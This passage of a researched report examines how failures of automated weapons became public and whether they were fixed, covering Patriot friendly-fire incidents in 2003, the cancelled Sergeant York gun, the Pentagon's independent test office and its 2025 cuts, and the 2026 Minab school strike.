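| Defense Science Board | Classified report; public summary, January 2005 | Poor IFF, weak sharing of the air picture, too much automation for the conditions | Repair IFF; more operator control; new software, displays and training |
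| Army Research Laboratory studies | Briefing to a general, October 2004; public reports from 2005 | Automation designed without enough thought for the crew; crews that trusted it too much | Redesign the crew's role; develop more expert crews |
| Army lessons-learned slides | Posted by mistake, November 2003 | Nobody passed on a warning about false tracks | Share such warnings between units |

Public access to the findings made the most obvious difference on 14 May 2004, when both governments published their conclusions about the Tornado. Central Command blamed the misidentification on the jet's IFF and said the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", without negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board agreed that the IFF had failed but listed seven other factors, five of which concerned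 the Patriot battery, its software or its rules. Someone who read only the American statement could have concluded that the problem was a faulty transponder on the British jet.

Britain published its summary as a matter of routine. The Ministry of Defence's *Military aircraft accident summary* explains that officials prepare one for Parliament after a full RAF inquiry into a serious accident. The public therefore learned about faults in an American weapon through this British procedure. The US Army did not need the published summary to learn what the British had found, because the Army and the RAF board had shared evidence during their investigations.

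Some of what the Army classified was already public elsewhere. In 2007 Hawley wrote that Patriot's culture had emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." The British summary had used almost the same words three years earlier. The Army board's bluntest finding was that Patriot was too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard". That finding is embarrassing, but an enemy could do little with it. The Army has a much better case for hiding the exact speeds and flight paths that Patriot uses to classify a missile, since an attacker could try to stay outside them.

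The Defense Science Board's public summary drew complaints that it was too general to use. It said that Patriot needed "more operator involvement and control" but did not specify which decisions operators should take back. John Pike, who ran the research website GlobalSecurity.org, called the unclassified material "pretty vague" in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). A spokesman for Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, quoted the summary's statement that two of the main shortfalls went beyond Patriot, but did not mention the shortfall that the board attributed to Patriot's own displays, software and operating philosophy.

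No investigator had complete data. A general acknowledged that not all of Patriot's data recorders were running during the nine interceptions, according to Government Executive's *Army claims perfect missile interception record in Iraq war* (2003). Riggs reported that the battalion that shot down the F/A-18 had no working recorders. The Defense Science Board had access to classified evidence but said there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

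### The slides on the Fort Bliss website

In November 2003 Pike found a confidential set of "Initial Lessons Learned" slides on the public website of Fort Bliss, the Texas base that housed the Army's air defence school. He copied them to his own site before the Army noticed its mistake and deleted the originals. Riggs reported on the slides in February 2004.

According to the slides, a Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, and doing so could have reduced the problem. The mistake on the website publicly revealed this failure to share information internally, and the Gettysburg investigation revealed a similar failure two decades later.

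Shortly before the war, Riggs was with soldiers in Kuwait who were watching an apparent Iraqi missile on their screens when a Raytheon employee burst in and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs's team that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. Rules for embedded reporters prevented the team from broadcasting this.

The Army had a reason for that restriction, because Iraq might have benefited from knowing that Patriot crews could not tell real missiles from false ones. But coalition pilots needed the warning most, and commanders could have given it to them in a classified briefing. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, said the only warning his son's squadron received was the news that a Patriot had destroyed the Tornado.

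Secrecy about the cause may not have protected much either. Theodore Postol, the physicist who had challenged the Army's claims in 1991, worked out an explanation without access to the investigations. His paper *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* argues that two similar radars tracking the same aircraft could produce a false ballistic missile track. Hawley later confirmed that radar interference had caused the false track on 2 April, though he did not say it happened exactly as Postol proposed. A foreign government's radar engineers could probably have made a similar guess.

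There is little sign that the slides led to a repair. Riggs's sources said that false tracks were still appearing in exercises at Fort Bliss in early 2004. The Army had recognised wider problems before the slides came out. In a July 2003 briefing, it described electronic identification of aircraft as having "low reliability", according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). In an internal information paper dated 19 September, *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), it told commanders that training and interoperability problems might have contributed to the friendly fire.

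### Warnings from before the war

Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. Hawley found that software upgrades had not fully fixed this and that information about the problem had not reached crew training. In a joint exercise in March 2000, Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice, according to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix Mode 4, which it said had performed badly in many training exercises.

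Hawley had given a more specific warning. In 1992 he wrote an unpublished paper on how automation affects people who command air defences, and he argued with Patriot's developers and trainers against relying on the automatic mode, but they did not take his advice. In 2004 he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry, and one of the inquiry's technical specialists told him that it had "predicted everything that happened". Hawley is describing his own foresight, so some caution is reasonable, but the test results support his main point that the risk was known.

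These examples show that internal sharing can fail even when the right people have the information. Publication had not worked any better for the 1988 Vincennes report, which specialists had discussed widely. Hawley reviewed the Army's assessments of how soldiers worked with Patriot, going back to the mid-1980s, and found no mention of the report.

The Army used the Vincennes research after its own shootdowns. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007), a guide for Patriot commanders, drew on more than ten years of Navy studies that followed the loss of Flight 655. The Navy had concluded that crews need deep technical and tactical knowledge, and practice in making decisions that fall outside routine drills. Publication had kept this lesson available to other services, but the Patriot community looked for it only after its shootdowns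 had killed three people.

### What prompted each change

| Change | Timing | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers on standby | Days after the Tornado was lost | Commanders' reaction |
| Air Force approval for every launch | After the F/A-18 was lost | The Air Force's reaction |
| New Patriot software and a larger command team | Planning under way by October 2003; tested in 2006 | Wartime failures and internal reviews |
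| Changes to British IFF equipment and checks | Under way by May 2004 | The RAF board and the commander who reviewed it |
| Study of crews and training | Began in 2004 | A general's request |
| "Weapon Safe" setting | After the war, by 2011 | Crews' continued use of standby |

After the F/A-18 was destroyed, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, imposed the strictest limit on their crews, barring them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Air Force pilots already distrusted the batteries. The National Interest's *Fact* recounts that some had dropped chaff, made evasive turns and called urgently for help when a Patriot radar locked on to them.

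This rule protected aircraft but weakened the defense against missiles. A ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so Hawley says the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to have no more missiles for Patriot to stop. In a heavier missile attack, the same restriction could have led to more deaths than it prevented, and both Hawley and the Defense Science Board accept that a large attack may require a high level of automation.

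The technical response also began before most of the publicity. An Army colonel presented a Patriot development plan that included a response to the war's lessons in early October 2003, according to the list of briefings in the Defense Science Board's summary. That was a month before the slides appeared online and seven months before the British published their findings. But the deaths were already public, so the Army may have acted partly because it expected to have to explain them.

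The effect of allied pressure is harder to measure. The RAF board recommended that the American boards receive its full report and that British liaison officers at Central Command follow up on what the Americans did. Britain therefore had a private way to press for reform, but neither Hawley nor the Defense Science Board credits Britain with a particular change to Patriot. Britain was also acting on a recommendation to modify the Tornado to warn the crew whenever the IFF failed.

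The Weapon Safe setting came about because some units kept putting their launchers on standby after the war, which risked a repeat of the accidental launch on 2 April. The setting keeps launchers ready but requires an operator to consent explicitly to each engagement. Hawley described it in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) as a step back from fully automated engagement.

### The general's request

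In early 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory to examine the shootdowns. In an email he described the operators' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." He worried that they were not vigilant, did not understand their displays and trusted the automation completely.

Publicity may have influenced Vane. Riggs's report and the "60 Minutes" coverage both appeared in February 2004, and Vane commanded the base whose website had released the slides. But the reason Hawley and Mares give is that he had reviewed the boards' conclusions and become convinced that human performance was part of the problem. Colonel Rob Jassey, who asked for a second year of work, had briefed the Defense Science Board on the shootdowns in October 2003. Internal sharing explains the project better than publicity does, because officers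 with access to the internal findings started it and kept it going.

Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the boards' documents, interviewing specialists and watching crews train. The team told Vane that the crews' mistakes stemmed from decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. Engineers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to people without testing whether they could handle it, and automation bias then caused the remaining damage.

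The team's two main recommendations were that the Army redesign the crew's role so that soldiers made the firing decisions, and that it develop more expert crews. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) explains that the first requires "positive human control", meaning that soldiers decide whether to shoot through conscious problem-solving rather than by accepting the machine's recommendation. By this standard, a crew that always fires when the computer recommends it has little control, even in semi-automatic mode.

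The Defense Science Board independently reached similar conclusions. It wanted training to include "confusing and complex scenarios" with surprises that crews had not been briefed on. Hawley and Mares warned against simply adding the false tracks of 2003 to the old drills, because the next anomaly would probably be different. Crews would have to learn when to doubt the system without losing all trust in it.

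### New software, familiar mistakes

The Army first tested its remedies on a large scale in 2006, in the third year of the laboratory's project. One remedy was a software upgrade called PDB-6, meant to correct many of the faults from the war. The Army also tried a fire coordination centre at battalion headquarters, similar in concept to the control room of an Aegis cruiser, because it no longer thought that two people in a van should run an engagement alone.

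Hawley's team began watching the test unit prepare in the autumn of 2005. The soldiers completed the scheduled training but did not reach the performance goals. Hawley reports that simulated friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them, such as lost tracks and broken network links, were still "all-too-frequent" during the test. Testers rewrote some events to work around the soldiers' weaknesses, which made it harder to tell how well the new software worked.

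The Army's evaluators concluded that PDB-6 required more operator training than the current standard provided. Hawley's team nevertheless came under "enormous pressure" to support a conditional release, with a promise to fix the problems later. The formal request for release largely left out the crews' difficulties.

Part of the explanation is bureaucratic. When a test reveals an equipment fault, the programme manager has to submit a plan to correct it, and the Army's independent evaluator monitors progress. When a test reveals poor training, the evaluator can inform the training command but cannot require a reply. Unlike equipment faults, training faults therefore had no one responsible for correcting them and no schedule for doing so. Publishing the test results would not have changed this, but it might have led Congress to ask who was responsible.

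The laboratory then worked with the air defence school to demonstrate better training, using expert instructors and repeated practice on difficult cases. The demonstration went well, and the Army began letting units obtain the extra simulators. But by 2011, according to Armed Forces Journal, the Army had done little to adopt the new teaching method, which Hawley considered the most important part. The head of the Pentagon's test office was still reporting that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard called for.

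### What lasted

Congress's auditors at GAO examined Patriot again in *Patriot Modernization* (2016) and found that the Army had improved identification significantly since 2003, but that the system still had a limited ability to tell aircraft, missiles and other objects apart. The finding came from a 2012 operational test that the Pentagon's test office had covered in a classified report. GAO published an unclassified summary and warned that the remaining shortfalls could lead to mistaken engagements or friendly fire.

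Individual batteries also remained isolated. In 2005 the Defense Science Board had expected a better-connected successor to replace Patriot by about 2015. GAO found that commanders were still asking for batteries to share data directly with other forces, without depending on battalion headquarters. The Army planned to begin fielding a network for this in fiscal year 2018. Commanders also wanted more training devices that crews could use in different settings.

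GAO's figures show that it was much easier to get money for equipment than to change training. The Army planned to spend about $2.9 billion on Patriot upgrades and a new radar between fiscal years 2013 and 2021. GAO complained that the Army had not set up a way to report the upgrades' progress against the original estimates of cost, schedule and performance, which left Congress with less information than it normally gets about a programme of that size.

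In 2017 Hawley judged that the most important lasting change was the Army's acceptance that Patriot can be wrong. By then, instructors used incidents like those of 2003 in training and taught trainees how to question the computer's classification. The Army had increased oversight of firing decisions, and the Air Force still had to approve any launch.

But training was not much longer than before, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script. Hawley concluded that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, regardless of the rules on human control. He had argued much the same in public reports for more than a decade, but the Army's training and personnel offices had not acted on most of it.

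## Public test reports and the office that writes them

Hawley could publish his criticisms of Patriot, but he worked for an Army laboratory and had no say in what the Army bought. The Pentagon's test office is harder to ignore because its director reports directly to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, and a major weapon cannot go into full production until the office has reported on it. But the director cannot order a service to fix a fault, so the office's influence depends on whether the people who control the money act on its reports. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger did so in August 1985, less than two years after Congress created the office, when he cancelled the Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun on which the Army had spent $1.8 billion.

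### Why Congress wanted an independent tester

In the early 1980s the Pentagon summarized weapon tests for Congress in documents called Congressional Data Sheets. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, testified in June 1983 that the sheets had improved somewhat since 1979 but still left out test results, conclusions and weaknesses. According to GAO's *Adequacy of DOD Operational Test and Evaluation*, officials were also giving test results too little weight because of pressure to field weapons. GAO supported a bill to create an independent director of operational testing.

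Congress could not have learned from the Sergeant York's data sheet, for example, that the gun kept breaking down. To test the gun's durability, the Army planned to fire 15,000 rounds and drive it 4,000 miles. Testers ran short of time and fired only about 3,600 rounds, and the gun broke down so often that it travelled less than 300 miles. As the GAO official Connor (1984) told a Senate committee, the data sheet mentioned only that there had been fewer test events than planned.

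Congress created the office in September 1983 over "vehement objections" from Pentagon leaders and the defence industry, according to the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* The Los Angeles Times' *Research, Testing, Production Phases Overlap* (1985) reported that the director's post then stayed vacant for many months.

The better-documented cause of the office's creation is that legislators had learned they were not getting the full results of tests on many weapons. The Sergeant York was not the main cause. In June 1983 the House rejected by a large margin an amendment to end the programme, and most of the bad publicity came a year after the law that created the office.

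### What the office can and cannot do

The President appoints the director and the Senate confirms the appointment. The U.S. Code's *§ 139. Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* lets the director advise the Secretary of Defense without any other official's approval. An older text of the same law, the U.S. Code's *10 USC 139*, requires the director to answer Congress's questions about operational testing, lets the Secretary comment on the office's reports to Congress, and entitles the office to enough professional staff to do its work.

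The director's recommendations are advisory. GAO described the 1983 law as requiring, before full production, a report confirming that a weapon was effective. The current law requires the office only to report whether the weapon is effective, so a Secretary can legally proceed to full production after a bad report. That may be politically difficult if legislators have read the report and can withhold funding.

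### A gun with automatic aim

The Army wanted a gun that could travel with its tanks and shoot down helicopters and low-flying aircraft at night and in bad weather. A radar would track the target and the shells, lasers would measure the distance, and a computer would predict the target's course and correct the aim. According to Washington Monthly's *Why DIVAD Wouldn't Die* (1984), the crew had little to do except switch the system on and pull the trigger when the computer signaled. (DIVAD, short for "division air defense", was the gun's other name.) European Stars and Stripes (1985) reported that the automated controls added as much as $2 million to a price of $6.5 million per gun.

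The aiming failed in two ways, one of them against aircraft that changed course. Radar can measure where an aircraft is, but the computer has to predict where it will be when the shells arrive. An aircraft attacking at 450 knots covers about 230 metres a second, so a turn while the shells are in the air can easily make them miss. The general running the programme told Gregg Easterbrook, who wrote the Washington Monthly article, that no computer could handle a manoeuvring target. One of the general's aides said the Army had concluded that Soviet pilots would not manoeuvre and that the gun would mainly shoot at helicopters.

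The gun also had trouble with helicopters. Its radar relied on the Doppler effect, the change in a signal's frequency when it bounces off something moving, and a hovering helicopter hardly moves. Easterbrook concluded that the radar could not track stationary targets. That seems too strong, because a hovering helicopter's rotor blades are still turning, and the gun's designers had reportedly programmed it to detect them. Officials who knew the test results gave European Stars and Stripes a narrower explanation, that the software could never distinguish low-flying targets, especially hovering helicopters, from the surrounding trees, rocks and hills.

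### Five years of tests

The Army tried to get the gun into service in six and a half years by using parts from existing weapons, testing less than usual and starting production before development was complete. It also left the two competing companies largely alone, visiting each for two days every quarter. Few officials could see the companies' data, partly because the Army wanted to protect commercial secrets and avoid a protest from the losing company. In 1978 the Pentagon's head of land warfare programmes asked the Army's manager how work on the gun was going, and the manager did not know.

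GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) gives the fullest account of what followed. The table combines it with Connor's testimony and Easterbrook's count of hits in the 1980 competition.

| Date | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June–November 1980 | Competition between prototypes | Ford Aerospace scored 9 hits and General Dynamics 19; both guns needed much more work |
| November 1981–January 1982 | Check on Ford's corrections | Some faults remained |
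| 1982 | Reliability test, planned to last seven months | Stopped because the prototype was unfit for testing |
| From March 1984 | Ford's tests of the first production gun | 18 of 26 specifications met; classifying targets by radar was among those not met |
| July 1984 | Five-day test ordered by Weinberger | Inconclusive |
| December 1984–May 1985 | Army test against the contract | 141 of 163 specifications met |
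| April–June 1985 | Operational test | Ineffective and unsuitable for combat, according to the test office |

Identifying targets was still a problem in 1985. Two of the unmet specifications were for correctly identifying certain incoming objects, though the details are classified. Reliability was also still a problem, as the gun's power system averaged 36 hours between failures against a requirement of 260.

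The Army approved production in May 1982, despite the faults that the check had found. It had negotiated fixed prices for the first three yearly batches, but the offers expired on set dates whether or not the gun had passed its tests, and officials worried that waiting would lose them a good price. GAO urged caution in reports in 1980 and 1983, and the Pentagon replied both times that the risks did not justify a delay. So public warnings from auditors had little effect while the Army still controlled testing and the production decision.

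### How the failures became public

Easterbrook first wrote about the gun in *The Atlantic* in 1982, relying mostly on unnamed sources. The Army and Ford denied much of the story, and the large newspapers and television networks did not follow up. One of his sources then gave documents to the Project on Military Procurement, a group that worked with whistleblowers, and its staff spent two years persuading other reporters to write about the gun. The Army also made the failures unusually visible by sending the first prototypes straight to its test and training centres, where they often broke down.

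In early 1984 a senior Pentagon official told the Army not to buy the third batch until it had solid results from realistic tests. The Army responded with the July test, which used a remote-controlled helicopter fitted with devices that strengthen a radar reflection. Easterbrook reported that the gun could not find the helicopter when it carried only one of these devices, and scored a hit only after the Army had raised the number to four. Army officers said the devices made the small helicopter look like a larger Soviet one. A Pentagon radar specialist told Easterbrook that the devices made the reflection many times stronger than that required.

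The official records are less damning. Army testers reported that the gun detected and tracked several targets at once, including under electronic interference. GAO found the results inconclusive because the conditions were unrealistic and there were too few trials, but it did not call the test rigged.

The Army then proposed adding about $1 billion worth of Stinger missiles to the gun. Easterbrook thinks this proposal and the July test finally made the programme a laughing stock in Congress. A House committee froze the programme's funding, and the Senate voted against buying more guns in fiscal year 1985. In September 1984 Weinberger put production on hold until further tests were complete. Time reported that Congress later agreed to fund more guns only if Weinberger certified that the weapon met the performance specifications in its contract.

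The order for realistic tests came months before the ridicule, so publicity did not start the Pentagon's doubts. But publicity probably made it harder for the Army to treat the July test as good enough.

### The verdict of 1985

The new office's first director, John Krings, criticised both the gun and its tests. In a letter to Representative Denny Smith, a former fighter pilot who opposed the programme, he wrote that the target aircraft in the June firing trials could neither manoeuvre nor hover. Ford was advertising that the gun had destroyed six of seven aircraft and all three helicopters. Smith replied that a video showed far more than 18 passes by the targets, so the company's figures left out how many chances the gun had needed. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Office Questions Value of DIVAD Gun Tests* (1985) reported the exchange almost four weeks before Weinberger's decision.

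The operational test used simulated battles instead. In 51 valid 30-minute trials, either the Sergeant York or the older Vulcan gun defended American forces against air attacks. The Army would count the Sergeant York as effective if it reduced losses from air attack by 27 to 36 percent compared with the Vulcan.

Evaluators reached different conclusions from the same test. The Army centre that ran the first evaluation thought 51 trials might be too few, so it gave more weight to over 1,200 separate opportunities to engage an aircraft. It judged the gun ineffective. The Army's operational test agency used the trials instead, left out some in which it thought the aircraft had posed no threat, and found that the gun met the standard. A third assessment, from the office of the Secretary of the Army, found the gun significantly better than the Vulcan. The Pentagon told GAO that the first evaluation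 was only a quick look and that the later ones used better data.

Krings's office agreed that the gun was better than the Vulcan but found that it did not adequately protect the troops. The Army wanted the gun to be available 90 percent of the time, but it was available at most 64 percent of the time in the test. Army evaluators estimated 33 percent after including time spent waiting for spare parts and other support.

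Weinberger accepted the test office's view and cancelled the gun on 27 August 1985. "The system didn't work well enough," he told reporters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Drops Gun After Seven Years and $1.8 Billion* (1985). Ford replied that the gun had met the Army's contract specifications, but GAO found 22 it had not met. Operational tests would matter even if Ford had been right, because a gun can meet every specification and still fail to protect tanks in battle. Ford's warranty covered the specifications and would not have obliged the company to fix such a gun.

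One of Weinberger's main reasons was the gun's range, which had little to do with automation. Soviet helicopters in the test could hover and fire missiles from up to six kilometres away, while the gun could reach only about four. James Ambrose, the Army's under secretary and a former vice president of Ford Aerospace, argued that this threat was largely theoretical, because pilots would struggle to hit anything from so far away in Europe's hills and cloud. Easterbrook had made much the same point, although he thought the gun was a disaster. If they were right, the test made the gun look worse than it would have been in a war. But that would not explain the gun's breakdowns or its trouble distinguishing helicopters from the ground behind them.

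The test office gave its verdict directly to Weinberger, so he did not depend on the press for it. Public disclosure mattered more earlier, when it helped turn Congress against the programme and a favourable report from the Army was no longer enough. A congressional aide told Time that Weinberger had to cancel the gun to keep his credibility with legislators. Weinberger said he was acting against the advice of "a lot of very trusted and able people". The gun probably would not have been cancelled that summer if only the Army had interpreted the results.

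Cancellation also left the troops without the new air defence they needed. A system using Stinger missiles filled the gap only years later, according to Defense Media Network. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that suppliers were still owed money for unfinished work and that many Army leaders had warned the claims would be high.

### The latrine fan and the reviewing stand

People often remember the Sergeant York for two stories. In one, its radar mistook a latrine fan for a helicopter. In the other, it swung its guns towards a stand full of senior officers, who ran for cover. In *The Sergeant York gun*, an article in the engineers' magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Adam (1987) mentioned both stories but warned that not everything published about the gun was necessarily true.

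The fan story has better evidence. Easterbrook traced it to Michael Duffy, a reporter for *Defense Week*, and said Ford officials had phoned Duffy and asked him to call the target a "building fan" or an "exhaust fan". If this is accurate, Ford was disputing what kind of fan it was, not whether the gun had locked on to one. *Shooting Down a Loser*, an editorial in the Los Angeles Times, later credited the story to congressional investigators and added that the gun had "presumably" blown the fan to bits, though Easterbrook had said only that the gun locked on.

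The story of the reviewing stand is less certain. Adam dates the reported incident to 4 February 1982, at Fort Bliss. Defense Media Network places it much later, during a demonstration for an audience that included Smith and other members of Congress, and reports several minor injuries. GAO's 1984 testimony and 1986 report mention neither the fan nor the stand. The 1986 report does describe a different danger from the turret, which could turn without an audible warning while the driver's head was exposed.

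Neither story is needed to show that the gun performed badly. They may have distracted readers from its more ordinary failures, such as a power system that lasted 36 hours.

### Whether the services fix what the office reports

After the cancellation, the Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations but said it needed no new guidance on technical risk because suitable rules had existed when the programme began. Officials had knowingly chosen a riskier strategy. GAO replied that the Pentagon would have to enforce the rules it had. In March 1986 the Pentagon revised its testing directive to include the requirements of the 1983 law. This change in written policy came more from the law than from the gun's cancellation.

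Patriot is a better case for judging whether later findings led to repairs, because it stayed in service. The Army improved its identification of aircraft after 2003 but had more trouble closing the gap in crew training, which the office was still reporting in 2011.

The office had more influence over the Sergeant York than over Patriot. Weinberger could refuse to buy more guns, but Patriot was already protecting troops and the Army could not easily do without it. This suggests the office's reports matter most before full production, when a bad report can cost a service funding it still wants.

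The office has also had successes. The advocacy group POGO, in *Independent Weapons Testing Comes Under Fire, Again*, credits it with identifying important deficiencies in the P-8A, a Navy patrol aircraft, and working with the Navy to improve its tests. But supporters tend to choose cases in which the office helped. No one appears to have published a systematic count of how many of its recommendations the services have carried out. Even a complete count could mislead if a corrected manual counted as much as a redesigned radar, or if it included repairs that engineers had already planned.

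### The cuts of 2025

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut work that the law did not require or that others already did, and to reduce its civilian staff. Congress asked GAO to examine the effects, and GAO published its findings in *Weapon Systems Testing* on 30 June 2026.

Before the order, the office had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). In June 2025 it had 30 posts, so it had lost 76 percent of its posts and at least 76 of its 106 staff. The office later regained some posts, and GAO's breakdown for January 2026 adds up to 45.

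| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total of these rows | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The May column totals 37 fewer posts than the 126 authorised. The missing posts may have belonged to units that the reorganisation abolished, but GAO's table includes no explanation for the difference. Land warfare had recovered least by January, with about a quarter of its former posts.

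The number of programmes the office monitored also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Breaking Defense reported that 173 was the number before the office removed 90 programmes, which would leave 83. GAO's table makes it more likely that 173 was the number after the removals, since 265 minus 90 is 175 and a few other changes could account for the difference. Some of the removed programmes had been cancelled or merged, so removing them did not reduce oversight. The office decided that it no longer needed to monitor others.

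GAO found that the cuts limited the "depth and breadth" of the office's work. The staff who assess individual weapons told the auditors that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They described gaps in specialities such as electronic warfare and said troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. These employees have an interest in defending their office, and it is too early to know how many faults they have missed. But an evaluator without a background in radar would plausibly be slower to notice that testers had made a target unrealistically easy to detect.

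GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to require oversight of weapons outside the category of major programmes, including classified weapons and "middle tier" programmes, which use a faster route into service. GAO also asked whether the Pentagon needed its own store of digital test data, instead of relying on one that a contractor manages. Without access to data from earlier tests, it would be harder to check whether a service had fixed a fault.

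### The case for a smaller office

Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that made it harder to get good weapons to troops quickly. He expected to save $300 million a year, which is more than $3 million for each of the 96 posts cut, so most of the saving presumably has to come from something other than salaries, such as contractors' work.

The services run their own operational tests, so the office duplicates some of their work. Three Army bodies had already assessed the Sergeant York's operational test when the Pentagon's office assessed it again. But the office disagreed with the Army's official view, and Weinberger sided with the office. A second opinion is most valuable when the first comes from an organisation that wants to buy the weapon. This case does not show that the office needed 126 civilian posts, or that every programme on its list deserved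 the same attention.

The claim that testing slows weapons down has some support. Weinberger said in 1985 that finishing every test before production was a "luxury of time" when a threat was urgent. The Pentagon told GAO that extra operational testing had helped delay the Sergeant York. Some specialists complain instead that Congress's emphasis on operational tests drew attention and resources away from earlier engineering tests, which can find faults when they are cheaper to fix.

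Testing less did not get the Sergeant York into service quickly. The Army had planned to field it by October 1983, but by the time of the cancellation it expected to do so in March 1987, 41 months late. GAO attributed 17 of those months to the loss of the first year's production money, which happened partly because the Army's hands-off approach had left budget officials without enough information to justify the purchase. In that instance, withholding test data from other parts of the government caused a delay. Production problems and the added tests also contributed, though GAO could not separate the effects of the Army's strategy from those of the gun's technical faults.

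GAO also found that seven Army weapons developed by the conventional route took an average of nearly 12 years to enter service, compared with a projected ten for the Sergeant York. The Multiple Launch Rocket System took just over six years under an accelerated plan similar to the Sergeant York's, even though the Army set aside time for an operational test before full production. Much of the difference is probably because the rocket system was simpler and did not have to find or follow moving targets. These programmes from the 1970s and 1980s are too few and too old to show how much time the office adds today, but they suggest that a weapon's immaturity can delay it more than operational testing does.

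## The Minab school strike of 2026: an investigation known through leaks

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Pentagon's test office reports on whether weapons work, but these missiles appear to have worked and hit the school because someone had wrongly put it on a target list. US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the attack, had prepared its targets with the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that does not launch missiles. Commanders remained responsible for deciding what to strike.

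A general from outside Centcom investigated the strike. As of early December 2026 there was no sign that the Pentagon had released the report, so the public knows its findings mainly through unnamed officials who spoke to reporters. The case shows what changed before any official account came out, but because of the leaks it cannot show what happens when a failure stays completely secret.

### The strike and the death toll

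Evidence beyond the leaks also indicates that American missiles hit the school. A video from the day of the strike shows a Tomahawk hitting the neighbouring compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's most powerful military force. Just Security notes that the United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks. Reuters found that between 28 February and 2 March the attackers hit nothing within five kilometres except the school and at least six buildings in the compound, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. This suggests that planners chose the school building as a target and that no missile went astray.

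Counts of the dead vary. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. An earlier Bloomberg article in the same paper, *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), gave nearly 200, including an estimated 120 children. Iranian officials said more than 175 children and teachers died (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported at least 168 dead. Amnesty International could not inspect the site and said in *Amnesty’s research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) that it could not independently corroborate the number of deaths.

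### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building once stood inside the IRGC compound. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that a wall had separated the building from the base since 2015 and that the school had its own entrances by early 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school also had a website.

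Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, told Congress in May that the school was on an "active IRGC cruise missile base" (Washington Examiner, *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site*, 2026). Amnesty International says it was next to a missile brigade's compound. The base explains why planners were attacking the area, but not why they aimed at the school.

US records still classified the building as an IRGC naval facility. According to unnamed people familiar with the inquiry, an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool in 2019. The tool was not connected to MIDB, the official database the military uses to develop targets. The Los Angeles Times reported that staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but that nobody updated the database.

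The database's weaknesses were already public. MIDB dates from the 1980s and often relies on people to enter information by hand. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in 2020 that it had "long-standing deficiencies" and could not meet current needs. Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, still treats MIDB as the authoritative source. Publishing the general problem in 2020 therefore did not get it fixed in time. A warning about a database may be easy to put off when it doesn't identify a particular building that might be bombed by mistake.

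Updating old target files takes a long time. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, intelligence staff began updating several thousand targets there, using new satellite images and other sources. They needed more than a year to update the critical information.

Some officials may also have known that the Iranian files were old. Three sources told CNN that the military had ignored repeated warnings to recheck outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If the sources are right, connecting the analyst's tool to MIDB would have fixed only part of the problem.

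### A thousand targets in a day

The fullest account of the planning comes from unnamed officials directly involved in the inquiry, whom Bloomberg interviewed for the investigation in the Los Angeles Times. They said the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming opening attack had left less time to finalise targets. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

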